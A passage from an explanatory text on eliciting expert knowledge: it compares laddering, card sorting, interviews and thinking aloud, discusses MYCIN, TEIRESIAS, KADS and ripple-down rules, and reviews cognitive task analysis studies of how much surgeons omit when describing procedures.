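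Laddering developed from the repertory grid and would have shown directly where peridotite belongs. The expert and the analyst draw a hierarchy together, starting from one item. The analyst moves down by asking for examples of an item and up by asking what several items have in common. If the items are tasks instead of objects, asking "why?" leads up to the goal and asking "how?" leads down to the steps. The analyst can also ask for the key difference between two neighbouring items. One geologist, asked to distinguish dolerite from granodiorite, said it depended on how much quartz they contained, then sorted other rocks by quartz as well.

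These tasks show how an expert divides up a subject, but not what the expert would want to know first about a new problem. For that, the analyst can use a limited-information task, also called twenty questions. The analyst has a case in mind and says almost nothing about it, so the expert has to ask for each fact. Shadbolt gives an example from a specialist in lighting for factory inspections. She first asked about the industry and the material, then the size of the object, how many of its surfaces the inspector would check, and how many kinds of fault to look for. She asked what the fault looked like only after that. It was a pencil mark on dark, unfinished wood, which she recognised as a problem of contrast.

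The analyst used this to write a rule that a black fault on a dark object makes contrast a problem. The rule leaves out the specialist's further comment that she would go and look, because pencil marks sometimes reflect light and then stand out under the right lamp.

The analyst must know enough to answer whatever the expert asks, and each case covers only a small part of the subject. Shadbolt suggests having a second expert play a client who telephones for advice. That expert can supply realistic answers, as in a PARI interview, though experts sometimes invent extremely hard cases to test each other.

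### The Nottingham experiments

From 1987, Mike Burton, Nigel Shadbolt and their colleagues at the University of Nottingham compared these tasks with interviews and thinking aloud. Shadbolt, O'Hara and Crow (1999), in *The experimental evaluation of knowledge acquisition techniques and methods*, look back on the series, which applied much the same design to several subjects:

| Year | Subject | Participants |
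|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Igneous rocks | 32 geology students |
| 1988 | Features left by glaciers | 32 geography students |
| 1990 | Flint tools | 8 archaeologists |
| 1990 | Pottery | 8 archaeologists |
| 1994 | Abdominal illness | 32 medical students |

Each participant either gave a structured interview or thought aloud while identifying specimens, and then did either a card sort or laddering. The researchers rewrote the results as if-then rules in plain English and counted the conditions, so a rule with one IF and two ANDs scored three. They divided the total by the minutes spent on the session and on transcribing it into rules.

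Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues (1990), in *The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques*, found thinking aloud the least efficient of the four techniques with the archaeologists, as they had with students. Corbridge, Rugg and colleagues (1994), in *Laddering*, found laddering the most productive technique in the medical study, and note that earlier studies had found the same. The 1999 review discusses the ranking but not the rates behind it, so it does not show how many hours an analyst would save by choosing laddering.

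The ranking depends heavily on transcription. In an invented example, a 40-minute think-aloud session yields 120 conditions but takes 200 minutes to turn into rules, while 40 minutes of laddering yields 60 conditions and takes 20 minutes. Counting all the time spent, thinking aloud yields 0.5 conditions a minute (120/240) and laddering yields 1 (60/60). But thinking aloud yields twice as much per minute of the expert's time, which may matter more to an analyst whose expert is available for one afternoon. Shadbolt and colleagues confirm that thinking aloud eventually captured a large amount of knowledge. Software can now transcribe a recording and draft rules from it quickly, so thinking aloud might rank higher if someone repeated the experiments.

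The measure also left out preparation, such as choosing the cards or learning enough about rocks to follow a geologist. As Shadbolt and colleagues describe the design, participants did the sorting or laddering after they had already spent a session on the subject, which may have helped those techniques.

Most of the participants were students, whom the researchers could recruit in large numbers. The archaeologists' broadly similar results are reassuring, but there were only eight of these experts across four combinations of techniques, or about two for each, and the flint and pottery specialists differed in some respects. Results also varied with personality in Corbridge and colleagues' medical and metal-corrosion studies, where introverts took longer to interview than extroverts but produced more rules.

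An earlier study with the lighting specialist, *Comparing knowledge elicitation techniques* (Schweickert, Burton and colleagues, 1987), was less favourable to sorting. An interview and twenty questions produced about the same number of rules, and a card sort produced fewer. When the researchers posted the rules to her for checking, she approved a similar proportion from each technique, but fewer of the rules from twenty questions were usable in the program they built.

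Research on software design also favours interviews for finding out what a new program should do. Davis, Dieste and colleagues (2006) reviewed experiments comparing ways to do this in *Effectiveness of Requirements Elicitation Techniques*. They concluded that interviews, preferably structured ones, were among the most effective techniques and that card sorting and thinking aloud tended to do worse. In *Updating a Systematic Review about Selection of Software Requirements Elicitation Techniques*, Dieste, Lopez and Ramos added 13 studies to the original 30 and reached the same conclusion, but found that laddering and card sorting were sometimes more efficient, and that laddering gathered fuller information than sorting. Many of their findings rest on two or three studies, because researchers had rarely tested the same techniques in the same way.

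Interviews can therefore bring out more knowledge in total, even though laddering brings out more per minute. The subject matter also affects the comparison, because rocks, flints and pots already have names and belong to families, which suits sorting and laddering. Shadbolt and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all their experiments involved identification, classification or diagnosis, so the results may not apply to experts who design bridges or plan battles.

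### Do different techniques reach different knowledge?

Each technique may reach a different kind of knowledge. On this view, thinking aloud shows when and how an expert uses a piece of knowledge, while sorting and laddering show how the expert classifies things. An analyst would then need several techniques, so their relative speed would matter less. Shadbolt cited a 1995 review of the comparisons for this idea, which he had written with Hoffman, Burton, Klein and others, but he wrote only that "it is alleged".

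Shadbolt's geology examples fit this pattern. He takes the fact that granite is coarse-grained from a laddering session. His think-aloud example gives a procedure, in which the geologist inspects the rock, then uses a hand lens, then puts a thin slice under a microscope. Sorting cards with rock names on them could not have produced that sequence, but the analyst could have put the names of tests on the cards instead, or used laddering to go through the steps. So the difference may come from what analysts usually ask about rather than from the technique.

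According to Nicholson, Burton's team expected interviews and thinking aloud to bring out procedures, and sorting and laddering to bring out facts, but the results of their 1987 experiment did not support this.

Shadbolt and colleagues nevertheless report that sorting and laddering tended to add to what participants had already said in the interview or think-aloud session. They also found that thinking aloud brought out knowledge that was difficult to get in other ways. These findings are compatible with the failed prediction, since two techniques can elicit different facts of the same kind. But a second interview might also have added something new, and no participant did the same technique twice. Comparing participants who switched techniques with participants who repeated one would show how much the switch contributes.

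Changing only the materials seems to make little difference. In *A comparison of sorting techniques in knowledge acquisition*, Rugg, Corbridge and colleagues compared sorting objects, cards and on-screen labels, with fruit as the subject. They found no significant differences in the types of knowledge people produced.

### Why a count of rules can mislead

All of these comparisons depend on how the researchers scored the results, and the number of conditions is a poor measure of their value. Shadbolt derives a rule for recognising andesite from the card sort, with seven conditions, one for each sort, and points out that many may be redundant. His table shows that two are enough, because andesite is the only one of the 18 rocks that is both fine-grained and of medium density. A program would identify the same rocks with either rule, but the long rule would score seven and the short one two.

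A wrong rule also scores as much as a right one. For example, the laddering session produced a rule that a medium-grained rock with an intermediate amount of quartz may be dacite, but the card sort put dacite in the fine-grained pile, as textbooks do.

Burton and colleagues produced the most awkward evidence themselves when they put people who knew nothing about a subject through knowledge elicitation. These people constructed plausible sets of rules from common sense alone, so an expert's high score may include much that anyone could have guessed. The researchers could have subtracted the rules that non-experts also produced to better estimate what each technique had drawn from the expert.

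In a follow-up to the 1987 experiment, experts rated the rules on a four-point scale from true to false. Such ratings can catch errors, but they do not distinguish important true rules from trivial ones. In the chemical plant fire, the chief's rule about cooling the tanks before using foam would have added only a few conditions to a count, but a crew that didn't know it might have let the tanks explode.

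A better test is to put the rules into a program and count the cases it gets right. Nicholson notes that Burton's team did not do this, so their results do not show which technique would have produced the most accurate program. The answer would also depend on the test cases, because the rule about foam affects the score only if one of them involves a hot tank.

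## Turning answers into rules and correcting them on new cases

MYCIN's team developed its rules by discussing real patients. At weekly meetings at Stanford in the early 1970s, physicians told the programmers what they thought a patient had and which findings pointed to it, and the group wrote the answer as an if-then rule. When the program made mistakes on other patients, the group discussed those next, and kept adding and correcting rules this way.

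Some of what the physicians said was lost in this process. A physician might say that a finding "makes you think of" an organism, but the rule needed a number. William Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, found that these numbers generally mixed two judgments: how likely the organism was and how important it was to consider it when choosing drugs. Someone reading a rule with a rating of 0.3 therefore could not tell whether the organism was an unlikely cause, or a very unlikely one that was too dangerous to ignore.

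### Tracing a wrong answer to a missing rule

Once there were hundreds of rules, a physician who saw a wrong conclusion could not easily find the rule responsible. Randall Davis's *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (1979) describes TEIRESIAS, a program he wrote so that an expert could find and fix such errors without a programmer.

In his example, MYCIN concludes that *E. coli* or *Pseudomonas* caused a patient's blood infection. The expert replies that *Pseudomonas* is wrong and that *Klebsiella* and *Proteus* are missing. TEIRESIAS starts with the wrong organism and prints the rule that led to it. The rule gives weak evidence (0.3) for *Pseudomonas* if the organism is a gram-negative rod of unknown family that can live with or without oxygen.

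The expert accepts the rule but says that it should not have applied here, because MYCIN should have identified the organism's family as Enterobacteriaceae, a group that includes many gut bacteria. TEIRESIAS prints the two rules that could have led to this conclusion and marks the condition that stopped each one. One rule, for instance, covers only infections caught in hospital. The expert says that both rules are correct and that neither should have applied. A rule must therefore be missing, so TEIRESIAS prompts the expert for one that would assign this organism to this family.

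The expert supplies a rule with two conditions, the type of infection and a sample from a normally sterile part of the body. TEIRESIAS compares it with the existing rules on the subject. Rules that mention the infection and the site usually also mention where the organism entered the body, so TEIRESIAS suggests adding the gut as the point of entry, and the expert agrees. When MYCIN runs the case again, *Pseudomonas* no longer appears in the results. The two missing organisms now appear because another rule could use the family.

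Davis argues that this is much easier for an expert than answering a general question about what the program should know, and that it may bring out rules the expert has never stated before. His example cannot show that it brings out such rules, because he created the error by deleting one of MYCIN's existing rules, and the program's log credits the replacement to him. He also says that the method suits the later stages of building a program, when only a few rules are missing.

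The extra condition about the gut is also open to doubt. TEIRESIAS took it from this patient's record, so the rule was certain to work for this patient, but Davis notes that the right condition might be broader. The expert may approve a suggestion because it sounds reasonable, as can happen with a trainee's restatement in teachback.

### MYCIN against physicians

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the MYCIN program with physicians on ten cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose varied and difficult cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident (a physician in training) and a medical student each prescribed drugs from the same written summaries. The researchers also included the treatment the patients had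 actually received in the comparison.

Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions. They did not know who had written them, or that one of the prescribers was a computer program.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases in which most evaluators accepted the prescription (of 10) | Cases in which the prescription missed a treatable organism (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
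| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Best-rated faculty specialist | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Actual treatment | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Average of the five faculty specialists | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest rating, but it beat the best-rated specialist by only two ratings out of 80. Because the trial had only ten cases, it is good evidence that MYCIN prescribed about as well as specialists but weak evidence that it prescribed better.

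No prescriber could have scored 100%, because the evaluators disagreed with each other. In one case, four chose penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, while the other four wanted to add a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. In all three cases where MYCIN's choice did not get majority approval, it had prescribed penicillin alone, and many or most evaluators preferred two drugs. This looks like a disagreement over how cautious to be before the laboratory identifies the organism, rather than a gap in MYCIN's medical facts.

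The trial also did not test the skill of noticing findings. MYCIN and the physicians drew their conclusions from summaries written after someone at the hospital had already noticed a patient's rash or asked how long the headache had lasted.

MYCIN gave good advice but did not come into daily use. In *Cognitive emulation in expert system design*, Slatter cites it as a technical success that its intended users never accepted, and adds that its builders made little or no explicit attempt to model how experts think.

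### What the rules left out

Clancey discovered how much MYCIN's rules left out when he built GUIDON, a program that tried to teach students from them. One rule said not to give the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight, but MYCIN did not contain the reason, which is that the drug binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth. Unlike a student who knows only the rule, a physician who knows the reason can see that discoloured teeth might be acceptable if no other drug would save the child's life.

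Under another rule, a very low white blood cell count suggested *E. coli*, *Pseudomonas* or *Klebsiella*. Clancey reconstructed the reasoning behind it. White cells fight infection, so a patient with few of them has weak defences. Bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can then cause an infection, and these three are among them. The rule contained none of the intermediate steps, and MYCIN's knowledge base did not even include the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

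The rules also left out strategy. MYCIN tried the rules on a topic in the order in which people had entered them, so it might ask whether a patient was an alcoholic before asking about steroids simply because the alcoholism rule had a lower number. When the order of conditions within a rule did have a purpose, the reason was not recorded in the rule. For example, some rules checked that the patient was over 17 before checking for alcoholism, which stopped the program from asking whether a small child drank.

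When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they normally went through. The reasons were therefore not missing just because the programmers had failed to write them down.

Asking again sometimes drew out the reason behind a rule. One rule gave separate ratings for four types of meningitis at five levels of protein in the spinal fluid. An expert summarised it by saying that low protein suggested a virus, while high protein suggested bacteria, a fungus or tuberculosis. The expert then said more generally that low protein meant a short illness and high protein a severe or long one, and finally explained that this was because infection stimulates protein production. A student could remember that explanation far more easily than the table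 of ratings.

An explanation can be useful without being true. Medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacteria because "bacteria eat glucose". Biologists have since rejected the explanation, but the sign is still valid and the phrase still helps people remember it. By the time of *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey had come to regard a rule's explanation as a rationale that people supply afterwards. It helps later readers understand and improve the rule but does not prove it correct.

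MYCIN could prescribe well because its rules skipped the intermediate steps of an infection, but the omission also made the rules poor material for teaching. Clancey did not conclude that MYCIN should have reasoned through every cause. Physicians often cannot observe the intermediate steps, and an expert who worked through them all in an ordinary case would be slow.

### Describing the task before writing the program

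One response was to record the missing structure before writing any code, as in KADS (usually expanded as Knowledge Analysis and Design Support). European researchers, including Joost Breuker and Bob Wielinga in Amsterdam, developed this method from the 1980s onwards.

A knowledge engineer using KADS first decides what type of task the expert performs, such as diagnosis or planning, and looks for a matching template in a library. The template lists the kinds of reasoning step that such a task usually needs, and so tells the engineer what to ask about. The resulting model keeps three things separate. For the white-cell example, they would be:

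- The facts of the field, for example that white cells fight infection and that *E. coli* lives in the gut.
- The reasoning steps that use these facts. The physician goes from a blood count to "weak defences", from there to a class of likely organisms, and then to a particular one.
- The order of the steps and the reason for it, such as considering the common causes before the rare ones.

Engineers design the program only after that. A gap in the model is easier to see than a gap in a long list of rules, and an engineer can reuse the reasoning steps in another field. But the expert has to wait longer to see the program make a mistake, and mistakes prompted many of MYCIN's corrections. A template that fits poorly can also distort the expert's answers, as the if-then format did in earlier projects.

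Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, warns that experts' mental picture of their work may differ from how they actually do it. What they say may differ from that picture, and what the engineer writes down may differ from what they say. A model could therefore match an expert's account closely and still misdescribe how the expert works.

### Justifying a conclusion in context

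The other response came from the people maintaining GARVAN-ES1, an expert system at the Garvan Institute in Sydney that added comments to hormone test results to help general practitioners interpret them. It was one of the first four medical expert systems in routine use, and its builders maintained it continuously from 1984 until at least 1989. Each new rule could make previously correct conclusions wrong, so the builders kept the cases that had required a change, which they called cornerstone cases, and ran them again after every edit.

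Paul Compton and his colleague Jansen noticed during this work that an expert would look at a case and give an opinion, offering reasons only when asked. Compton and Jansen concluded that experts justify their conclusions rather than report how they reached them, and that the justification depends on the context. A furniture restorer who says that a board is oak could reasonably point to its flecks if a customer thinks it is chestnut, and to its open pores if the customer thinks it is pine, though neither feature defines oak.

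This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's view that people construct reasons for their judgments, but Compton and Jansen drew a practical lesson from it. If a reason holds only in the context in which the expert gave it, the program should store it with that context. They called their method ripple-down rules. It works as follows:

1. The program tests a case against the first rule. If the rule applies, the program goes on to its exceptions, and if not, to the next alternative. The last rule that applied supplies the conclusion.
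2. The expert reads the conclusion. If it is right, nothing changes.
3. If it is wrong, the expert gives the right one. The program shows the stored case that led someone to write the faulty rule, and the expert names a feature that distinguishes the new case from it.
4. That feature becomes the condition of a new rule, which the program attaches at the point where the error occurred, along with the new case.

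Richards illustrates this with animals. The tree starts with a default rule that gives no conclusion. The first three cases might go like this:

| Case | Program's conclusion | Expert's conclusion | Feature the expert names | Where the new rule goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croaks, breeds in water | None | Frog | Croaks | Under the default |
| Growls, has black spots, suckles its young | None | Leopard | Black spots | Alternative to the frog rule |
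| Croaks, has black spots and short back legs, breeds in water | Frog | Toad | Short back legs | Exception to the frog rule |

The third animal has black spots, but the program never tests the leopard rule because the frog rule already applies. The expert therefore only has to say how this animal differs from the stored frog. Afterwards, the tree reads:

> IF it croaks, THEN it is a frog,
> EXCEPT IF it has short back legs, THEN it is a toad.
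> OTHERWISE, IF it has black spots, THEN it is a leopard.

If the program runs the first case again, the frog rule applies and the toad exception doesn't, so the program still classifies the animal as a frog. The leopard's classification doesn't change either, because the program checks the new exception only for animals that croak. Adding a rule therefore need not become harder as the tree grows.

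The protection covers only stored cases. The expert could have chosen the black spots as the distinguishing feature, since the stored frog has none. The program would then have called every spotted frog a toad, including any it had previously identified correctly but not stored. The leopard rule is also too broad, because it would apply to a Dalmatian. Ripple-down rules allow such errors on the assumption that an expert will notice them and add another exception.

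### Rules in daily use

The first ripple-down system in routine use was PEIRS, which wrote comments on blood and other chemical test results at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. According to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, a trainee pathologist built about 2,000 rules, only about 200 of them before the system went into use. The laboratory issued about 500 reports a day. PEIRS commented on about 100 of them, and a pathologist checked each comment. PEIRS ended when the hospital installed a new information system that could not exchange cases with it.

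PEIRS allowed only one conclusion per case, although a patient may have problems with both the thyroid and the kidneys. Later versions follow every path that applies and can give several conclusions. Pacific Knowledge Systems, a company that members of the PEIRS group helped to found, sells one of these versions to laboratories. Pathologists write the rules themselves after a few days' training, and the largest set has about 16,000 rules.

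Experts typically take a minute or two to add a rule. One set grew to 3,000 rules over eight years, and adding them took about 28 hours in the first year and about ten or less in each later year. That is at most about 98 hours, or roughly two minutes a rule. In *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition*, Compton, Peters and colleagues found from the company's logs that the time needed to add a rule did not depend on the size or age of the rule set.

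Compton owns a small stake in the company, but logs of this kind are better evidence than a user's impression. The figure is low partly because the logs start timing only when a pathologist begins to add a rule, after they have read the report, seen the error and thought of the feature that matters. The months that a knowledge engineer spent interviewing experts for earlier systems included that thinking. The speed also doesn't show that the rules are accurate.

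There is some evidence that features chosen by people carry over to new cases. IBM researchers used ripple-down rules to clean up Indian street addresses and compared them with methods that learned from examples. All did about equally well on addresses from the area that supplied the examples, but the ripple-down rules did much better on addresses from across India.

How these systems compare with KADS is less clear. *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition*, which discusses both approaches, calls for an experiment to measure how effective such tools are.

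### Where correcting cases fails

Correcting rules on new cases is a slow way to cover rare conditions. At 500 reports a day, a pattern that occurs once in 100,000 reports turns up about every 200 days, and until it does, the program may have no rule for it. A pathologist who has seen the pattern once could describe it in an interview without waiting for another case. Ripple-down rules can also use invented cases, but then someone has to think of them, which waiting for real cases was meant to avoid.

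The expert also has to see the error. Pacific Knowledge Systems' customers now issue over 80% of their patient-specific reports without a human check, so a wrong comment on a rare case might go straight to the patient's doctor. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* proposes that a program should recognise a case beyond its competence and request help. Richards describes one attempt, which warned the pathologist when a case had a value outside the range already accepted for its conclusion. The program needed extra knowledge to avoid pointless warnings, such as one about ovulation in a male patient. At the end of 2024, *Paul Compton's home page* still listed recognising unfamiliar cases as a current research goal.

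Changes in practice are also hard to handle, because the original method lets experts override rules but not delete or edit them. If an expert using Richards's single-conclusion tree of five animals later decides to report whether each one is a mammal or an amphibian as well, they have to override all five rules, and the tree grows to ten. If a laboratory changes its threshold for an abnormal hormone result, it may have to add exceptions to hundreds of rules, and the stored cases carry conclusions that were right only under the old practice. In a KADS model, the threshold would ideally be a single fact that the engineer could change once.

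Errors are hardest to correct when they involve features that nobody recorded, because an expert can build a rule only from what is in the case record. If a hospital's records have no entry for the dull eyes that worried the neonatal nurses, a nurse can mark the program's conclusion as wrong but cannot supply a condition that would correct it. She may choose the nearest recorded feature, such as a slightly slow heartbeat, and the program will then apply her rule to babies who look well. If the misjudged case has the same entries as the one it is compared with, she has no feature to choose, but the analyst then knows to ask what she saw.

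## How much of the relevant knowledge interviews recover

When a new case leads to a wrong conclusion, the analyst knows that at least one rule is missing. Knowing earlier how much an expert has left out would help, but nobody has a complete record of the expert's knowledge to check an interview against. Researchers therefore interview several experts, merge their accounts into a gold-standard list of the steps and decisions in the task, and count how many items each expert mentioned.

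### Making the list

Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, describe making such a list for an open cricothyrotomy. In this emergency operation, a surgeon cuts through the front of the neck into the airway and inserts a breathing tube. The researchers interviewed six trauma surgeons separately. They asked each about the equipment, the steps, when to operate and when not to, and what would make them choose one alternative over another. Each surgeon corrected a write-up of their own interview. The researchers then combined the six versions into one document and sent it to all six surgeons for further corrections.

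To score an expert, someone reads a transcript and ticks off the items the expert mentioned. The score depends on what counts as a mention. A surgeon who says "steady the windpipe" has said what to do, but not which hand to use or how to hold the windpipe.

The share of knowledge that an interview recovers also depends on how finely the analyst divides the task. Campbell and colleagues used a checklist of 17 steps for the operation, whereas a later study of the same operation from the same university used a list of 46 items. A surgeon could give the same description and score well on the first list but badly on the second.

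### Surgeons describing operations

The 46-item list comes from *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), by Sullivan, Yates and colleagues. They filmed three expert surgeons teaching a cricothyrotomy, and interviewed three others as well to help establish the list. On average, the surgeons left out more than half of it while teaching:

| Type of item | Number on the list | Average number omitted while teaching |
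|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Actions | 27 | 14 (51%) |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 (73%) |

They explained how to carry out an action even less often, for only 13% of the 27 actions.

The three surgeons then described the operation in interviews. Without prompts, they mentioned an average of 20 of the 46 items (44%). With the analyst's prompts, the average rose to 31 (66%), so a typical surgeon still left out a third of the list. The study had no comparison group of surgeons who repeated their description without prompts, so some of the gain may have come from going over the operation a second time.

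The figure for decisions is the least certain, because the list had only five. If each surgeon had mentioned one more decision, the omission rate would have fallen from 73% to 53%.

An earlier study, *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues, 2008), found similar results for colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a flexible camera. The researchers filmed three surgeons whom their department considered outstanding teachers, and who knew that the residents watching had little experience of the procedure. The researchers told the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. The surgeons mentioned between 46% and 61% of the 26 steps, explained how to do between 26% and 50% of them, and mentioned between 25% and 43% of the decisions.

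Sullivan and colleagues attribute the gaps to automaticity, but some may have a simpler explanation. The gaps include obtaining the patient's consent, checking the equipment, and choosing between a cold wire loop and a heated one to remove a growth. A surgeon whose patient has already signed the consent form and has no growths has little reason to mention these. Sullivan and colleagues acknowledge that a more difficult procedure might have prompted surgeons to say more. A surgeon may be able to explain something they did not say on film, just as the geologist described glassy rocks only when asked.

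Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) avoided this problem in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* by asking surgeons outside the operating room to describe how to insert a femoral artery shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past an injury in the main artery of the thigh. Four trauma surgeons described the procedure from memory, and five described it with instruments and visual aids in front of them. One more surgeon, picked at random, had a cognitive task analysis interview.

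The surgeons who relied on memory alone omitted nearly 70% of the decisions. Having the instruments to hand helped surgeons describe the steps more fully, but an interview with one surgeon produced a more complete description than surgeons gave without an interviewer, with or without the instruments. This fits the cricothyrotomy results, though only one surgeon was interviewed, and that surgeon may have been better at explaining than the other nine.

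### The claim that experts omit 70%

Papers often reduce these studies to a single number. Yates, Feldon and Clark, in *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills for research*, state that experts omit about 70% of their decisions when they describe a complex task. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* repeats the figure as a general fact about medical experts teaching novices. Jury (2015), in *Using Individual Cognitive Task Analysis to Capture Expert Writing Instruction*, says more loosely that experts may omit "up to 70% of critical information". Jury interviewed three teachers about how they teach essay writing, had a fourth check the merged list, and concluded that the results confirmed the claim.

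The surgical studies do support the claim about decisions. Surgeons omitted 73% of the decisions in the cricothyrotomy study, about 65% on average in the colonoscopy study, and nearly 70% when they described the shunt from memory. But the three studies included ten surgeons in all, and the research teams had members in common.

The figure covers decisions, and the evidence does not support extending it to everything an expert knows. Surgeons teaching the cricothyrotomy omitted about half of the actions and about 60% of the whole list. Jury's "up to 70%" is hard to test because almost any lower figure would agree with it, but one of the colonoscopy surgeons exceeded it by omitting 75% of the decisions.

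All these figures measure what experts say unprompted, so they do not show how much an interview misses. For the cricothyrotomy, a prompted interview missed 34% of the list. The paper on neonatal resuscitation reports that prompting yielded "22% more steps", but the rise from 44% to 66% is 22 percentage points, or about 50% more steps.

Both surgical teams also cite a study of computer programmers by Chao and Salvendy (1994) as evidence that experts leave things out. Its results varied widely between tasks, and it is more informative about the effect of adding experts.

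### How coverage grows with the number of experts

If experts forget different things, a second expert will supply some of what the first left out. Suppose that item *i* on a complete list has probability *p*ᵢ of coming up in an interview with any one expert. The chance that *n* experts all fail to mention it is (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ, provided that their omissions are independent of each other. The expected coverage is therefore the average, over all the items, of

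> 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ

In an invented example, a task has 40 items. Half are easy to report, with a probability of 0.7, and half are hard, with a probability of 0.2:

| Experts | Easy items covered | Hard items covered | All 40 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 20% | 45% |
| 3 | 97% | 49% | 73% |
| 6 | nearly 100% | 74% | 87% |

Three experts are enough to collect almost all the items that are easy to report, so later experts add only hard ones. If the analyst stops after one or two interviews, most of the missing items will be hard to report, and these may be the ones a trainee most needs.

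Chao and Salvendy measured this growth for three tasks. According to a summary by Feldon (2007), in *Implications of Research on Expertise for Curriculum and Pedagogy*, they recorded what expert programmers did while troubleshooting and then checked how much of it the programmers' explanations covered:

| Task | One expert, at most | Six experts together |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 41% | 87% |
| Debugging | 53% | 88% |
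| Interpretation | 29% | 62% |

An analyst who relied on one programmer would have missed at least 71% of the actions in the interpretation task, which is close to the popular figure. In the debugging task, the analyst would have missed perhaps only 47%.

Interviewing six experts helped a great deal, but less than it would have if every action had been equally easy to report. If each expert had a 29% chance of reporting each action in the interpretation task, the formula predicts that six would cover 87% of the actions, but they covered 62%. Part of the difference could arise because 29% was the most any one expert explained, and the average was presumably lower. But the average would have to be about 15% to account for all of it. More likely, some actions were much harder to report than others, or the experts tended to leave out the same ones. The second possibility matters to anyone recruiting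 surgeons from a single hospital, because people who trained together may leave out the same actions.

The technique made less difference than the number of experts. In *Development of a methodology for optimizing the elicited knowledge*, a dissertation supervised by Salvendy, Chao compared interviews, thinking aloud, repertory grids and induction, in which a program derives rules from examples. The three tasks were again diagnosis, debugging and interpretation. In debugging, interviews and induction produced better results than thinking aloud or grids. The techniques did not differ significantly in the other two tasks, but with only 24 participants, or about six per technique if they were divided evenly, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Induction and grids took less time, as sorting tasks did in the Nottingham experiments. Participants' cognitive abilities also affected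 how much they reported, so choosing the right expert may matter as much as choosing the right technique.

There is no agreed number of experts to interview. Sullivan and colleagues used three because research in other fields suggested that two to five would be enough, but they write that the number needed for surgery was unknown. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* typically calls for more than 15, though developers can also judge the number by whether new interviews still add anything. It allows three to six months for the work. In the invented example, going from six experts to 15 would raise coverage from 87% to 98%. Whether the nine extra interviews are justified depends on what happens if a trainee doesn't know the missing items, and they may well be justified for an emergency operation on the neck.

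### Items that no expert mentions

The formula can make an analyst overconfident because it describes coverage of a complete list, which the analyst never has. Suppose the task in the example has ten more items that no expert ever mentions. Six experts then cover about 69% of the 50 items, not 87%. Fifteen experts cover 79%, and adding more experts can never raise coverage above 80%.

Nothing in the interviews would show that these ten items exist. By the fifteenth interview the experts would be adding almost nothing new, because they would have run out of things they could say. An analyst who had decided to stop at that point would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the list was complete.

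Leaving out items that no interviewee mentioned also inflates the scores of individual experts. In the example, one expert mentions 18 of the 40 reportable items on average, or 45%. If the analyst builds the list from six interviews, including this expert's, it will contain about 35 items and the expert will score about 52%. With three interviews, the list will contain about 29 items and the expert will score about 62%. Sullivan and colleagues scored their three colonoscopy surgeons against a list made from those surgeons' own interviews, so the true omission rates may have been higher than the reported ones. They found no independent standard in the literature and say that other experts might have produced different results.

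A list can also include unnecessary items. If one surgeon has a habit that the others consider harmless, it may stay in the merged list, and a colleague who doesn't share it will then appear to have forgotten something. This is more likely in Jury's subject than in surgery, because two good teachers may reach the same result by different methods. A fourth expert who checks the list, as in Jury's study, can remove such items and add some that the first three forgot, but cannot add what nobody in the profession can put into words.

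An analyst needs evidence from outside the interviews to find those items. Chao and Salvendy had a record of what the programmers did. A video of an operation similarly records the surgeons' actions, but not decisions that leave no visible trace, such as deciding not to push the camera any further. Another test is to have a learner follow the list on a model and see where they get stuck. If the learner completes every step correctly and the tube still won't go in, the list must be missing something the surgeons do.

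### Whether training based on the lists works better

Even an incomplete list may be much better than what instructors would otherwise teach from. In *Cognitive Task Analysis–Based Training*, Tofel-Grehl and Feldon (2013) pooled studies from many fields. Learners whose training drew on cognitive task analysis scored an average of 0.87 standard deviations higher than those who had other training. An average learner in the first group would do better than about 80% of the second. The benefit varied substantially with the method of analysis and the setting. The gap in the Sherlock trial of aircraft technicians was similar.

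Results from surgery look even better. Edwards, Coombs and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery*, found 12 studies with 327 participants and combined the results of five randomised trials. Surgical trainees taught this way outscored conventionally trained ones by 1.36 standard deviations in knowledge of the procedure and 2.06 in technique. The second figure would put an average trainee above about 98% of the comparison group. Few kinds of training have effects that large, so it is worth checking how the researchers made the comparison.

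Campbell and colleagues randomly assigned 26 medical students and surgical residents to learn the cricothyrotomy either from the usual lecture, demonstration and practice or from the same kind of session based on the gold-standard list. Surgeons who did not know which group each learner belonged to then scored them as they operated on a model. The group taught from the list averaged 17.75 points out of 19, and the other group averaged 15.14. Some of this advantage may have come from rehearsing the items on the test, because the surgeons' checklist was drawn from the same list and only the group taught from it had used a written guide based on it during practice.

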